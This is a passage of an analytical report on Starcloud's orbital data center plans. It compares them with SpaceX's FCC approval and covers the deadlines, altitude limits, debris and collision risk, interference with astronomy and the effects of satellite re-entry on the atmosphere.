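On 1 December Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Starcloud had been helping Nvidia develop another space version of Vera Rubin, the Space-1 module. It isn't clear whether Kyber Galaxy replaces that module, includes it or is a separate product.

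Starcloud could benefit if Nvidia sells Kyber Galaxy to any buyer. SpaceX would probably order far more units than Starcloud could, which would help pay for the engineering and lower the price. SpaceX might also find the early faults. But Starcloud would lose some of its technical lead, because competitors could buy chips already protected against radiation and launch damage. Hardware designed around SpaceX's satellites might also not suit Starcloud-3's cooling and power systems.

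It would be worse for Starcloud if Nvidia reserved the platform for SpaceX. 瓦砾村夫's summary of the August earnings call mentions an "exclusive" partnership with Nvidia on Vera Rubin, without explaining what is exclusive. It could simply mean that SpaceX will use only Nvidia's chips. Starcloud announced Nvidia's investment 16 days after the call and said it would spend part of the money on engineering work with Nvidia, so the SpaceX partnership probably doesn't stop Nvidia from supplying Starcloud. Nvidia also has good reason to supply both, since it earns money on every chip.

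### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest. It set four deadlines, although SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the agency's usual ones, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A satellite counts toward a deadline only if it is working in its assigned orbit.

The third column below shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to add each day after the previous deadline, not counting replacements. The last column applies the same percentages to Starcloud.

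| Deadline | SpaceX satellites working | Added per day | Starcloud equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 | 8,800 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 | 44,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 | 88,000 |

In the final two years of deployment, SpaceX would have to launch 350,000 to 500,000 tons a year, assuming each satellite weighs 1.4 to 2 tons. That would take six to nine full Starships a day. The first deadline is much easier to meet, and it falls almost three years after the date by which Musk expects orbital data centers to overtake those on Earth.

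The order also limits where SpaceX can fly. SpaceX proposed six altitude bands, and the FCC accepted its debris plan for the two below 600 km. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), SpaceX has to submit a final plan and get its license modified before using the other four, which start at 686 km or higher. The FCC also deferred a request to leave some dead satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of bringing them down.

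SpaceX may use radio only as a backup to its lasers. It must not interfere with other authorized users and must accept interference from them. Twice a year it must report how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach.

### Where Starcloud's application stands

The FCC accepted Starcloud's application for filing on 13 March. Acceptance means the agency has agreed to consider the application and is inviting comments on it, but it does not give the company permission to launch anything. In SpaceX's case, the FCC gave objectors 30 days to file, SpaceX ten more days to respond, and the objectors another week to reply. The decision came eight months after that.

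The Secure World Foundation filed comments on Starcloud's proposal on 10 April, and the American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2026) filed its own on 13 April. EconoTimes reported that, as of 26 November, the FCC was still reviewing the other orbital data center proposals and intended to decide them under its regular procedures. The FCC doesn't appear to have decided Starcloud's proposal by early December.

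SpaceX waited 294 days between the acceptance and approval of its application. The same wait would give Starcloud a decision around 1 January 2027, but the FCC hasn't committed to a date. The delay has had little effect on the company so far, since it can't launch Starcloud-3 before mid-2028.

The SpaceX decision is mostly good news for Starcloud because it shows that the FCC will license a huge constellation before the operator has settled its design. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the agency also ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. Objections on those grounds probably won't block Starcloud either.

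Altitude could be a bigger problem. Starcloud wants to fly at 600 to 850 km, entirely above the altitude beyond which the FCC required SpaceX to submit a final debris plan. If the FCC treats Starcloud the same way, the company could receive a license and still need another approval before launching its first Starcloud-3.

If the FCC gave Starcloud deadlines like SpaceX's, the company could meet the 2035 deadline but not the later ones, because its planned factory could sustain only about 26,000 satellites.

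Starcloud would also have to share orbital space with its rival. SpaceX's March arrangement puts almost 245,000 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 707 and 744 km, in the middle of the range Starcloud wants. SpaceX says it claims no exclusive right to any orbit, but its rings of satellites would be less than 2 km apart in altitude, and a Starcloud satellite would have difficulty operating safely between them.

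### Collisions and debris

The standard safety limits apply to one satellite at a time. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on Starcloud’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) argues that small risks add up when a company launches tens of thousands of satellites. One limit allows each satellite a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. If all 88,000 satellites only just met that limit, Starcloud should expect 88 collisions per generation of satellites, or about 18 a year. For a million satellites, the figure would be 1,000 per generation.

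Those numbers are a worst case, because working satellites can steer away from most tracked objects. The main danger comes from satellites that operators can no longer control. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead objects in orbit (*FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026).

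The foundation asked the FCC to refuse or postpone all the exemptions Starcloud requested until the company supplied enough detail to assess the whole constellation. It also proposed approval in stages, requiring Starcloud to meet safety targets before it could expand. It noted that the company had launched only one demonstration satellite and that good practice with one wouldn't automatically carry over to thousands.

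The FCC's terms for SpaceX go partway toward this. The regular reports and the separate approval needed above 600 km give the agency chances to intervene, but the deadlines require SpaceX to expand on schedule instead of waiting until it meets a safety target.

SpaceX told its critics that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. Most Starlink satellites, however, fly at about 550 km or lower, where a dead one falls within a few years. A satellite that failed at 1,000 km could remain in orbit for centuries unless it was unusually light for its size. SpaceX's record is therefore better evidence about the two lower bands than about the four higher ones.

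SpaceX also calculated that Starmind would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. The arithmetic is right if each ring of satellites is a tube 1 km wide. But the satellites would be concentrated in a few narrow bands, and other spacecraft and debris would cross those bands at several kilometers per second. The risk of collision depends more on how often objects cross and how large the satellites are than on the share of space they occupy.

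Amazon, which runs a competing internet constellation, warned of a "wall of satellites" that would make it harder to launch rockets. SpaceX called this absurd and said that more than 10,000 Starlink satellites had not significantly limited launch times. SpaceX shares its satellites' positions and has moved some of them for Amazon's launches. A rocket crossing a ring of satellites with 4 km gaps would be unlikely to hit one, but the gaps would be too narrow for a launch company that wanted several kilometers of clearance.

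### Brightness, heat and radio noise

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects. The faintest stars most people can see in a dark sky are about magnitude 6. SpaceX says it is aiming for magnitude 7 or fainter, the limit that astronomical organizations recommend.

That is a demanding goal for such large satellites. A sunlit white card 32 cm square, facing an observer 1,000 km away, would be about magnitude 7. The face of a Starcloud-3 would be about 13,000 times as large.

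A dawn-dusk satellite keeps its solar panels facing the Sun, so people on the night side of the Earth would mostly see their unlit backs. This should make Starcloud's satellites much fainter than their size suggests, provided that the radiators and body don't reflect sunlight downward. The half of Starmind in 30-degree orbits would have less of this advantage, because soon after sunset an observer looking away from the Sun could see the lit side of the panels.

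SpaceX is testing several remedies, including shading the satellites and turning their panels and radiators. In its application, Starcloud promises only established methods. Neither company has flown a satellite of this size, so nobody can yet measure whether the methods work.

Preeti Cowan, an astronomer at the University of Auckland, expects the satellites to be easily visible to the naked eye. She said in Ilanko (2026), *US authorises a million satellites for data centres*, that they could brighten the whole night sky and hide asteroids that might threaten the Earth. Michele Bannister of the University of Canterbury pointed out that people can often see satellites from existing, much smaller constellations. GeekRadar reports that the AAS also objects to the high orbits, because higher satellites stay in sunlight longer after dark.

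Their heat is harder to hide from telescopes. A radiator near room temperature glows most strongly at about 10 micrometers, in a wavelength range that ground-based infrared telescopes use. Turning the radiator away from the Earth might help, but it still has to give off all the heat from the chips. SpaceX says that no widely accepted limits exist for this kind of interference and that it will work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many US telescopes, to develop some.

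Cowan also worries that electronics on the satellites will leak radio noise that drowns out faint signals from space. In its March reply, SpaceX said it would filter its transmitters and use them only when its lasers failed. These measures address deliberate transmissions but not noise from the computers, which would run almost all the time.

SpaceX's promises to astronomers are largely voluntary because the FCC says it has no authority over satellites' effects on astronomy. After the November decision, the American Astronomical Society said the FCC should consider these effects because no other licensing agency can.

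### Burning up satellites

When a satellite burns up on re-entry, its aluminum forms tiny oxide particles high in the atmosphere. As they drift down, these particles may damage the ozone layer and change how the air absorbs heat. The Secure World Foundation says scientists don't yet fully understand the effects of re-entries on this scale.

If its satellites lasted five years, Starcloud's full constellation would send about 53,000 tons of them into the atmosphere each year. A fleet of 26,000 would send 15,600 tons a year. Starmind would add 280,000 to 400,000 tons a year if its satellites also lasted five years and all re-entered. Estimates of the material that meteors and dust bring in naturally vary widely but are often around 10,000 tons a year, and little of that is aluminum.

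SpaceX acknowledged the gaps in knowledge. It plans to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum and adjust if it finds harmful effects. It also plans to time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them, and argues that reusable rockets reduce the damage from each launch. Starting small is a reasonable way to learn, but the FCC's deadlines leave only three years between 100,000 working satellites and 500,000, which may be too short to detect slow changes in the atmosphere.

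The safest way to dispose of a satellite depends on which risk matters most. Starcloud says its satellites will burn up completely, which would protect people on the ground but leave all the material in the atmosphere. SpaceX's disposal orbits around the Earth would keep that material out of the atmosphere but would leave large dead satellites in space. Sending satellites into orbit around the Sun would avoid both problems, but each one would need far more propellant and would have to keep working long enough to get there.
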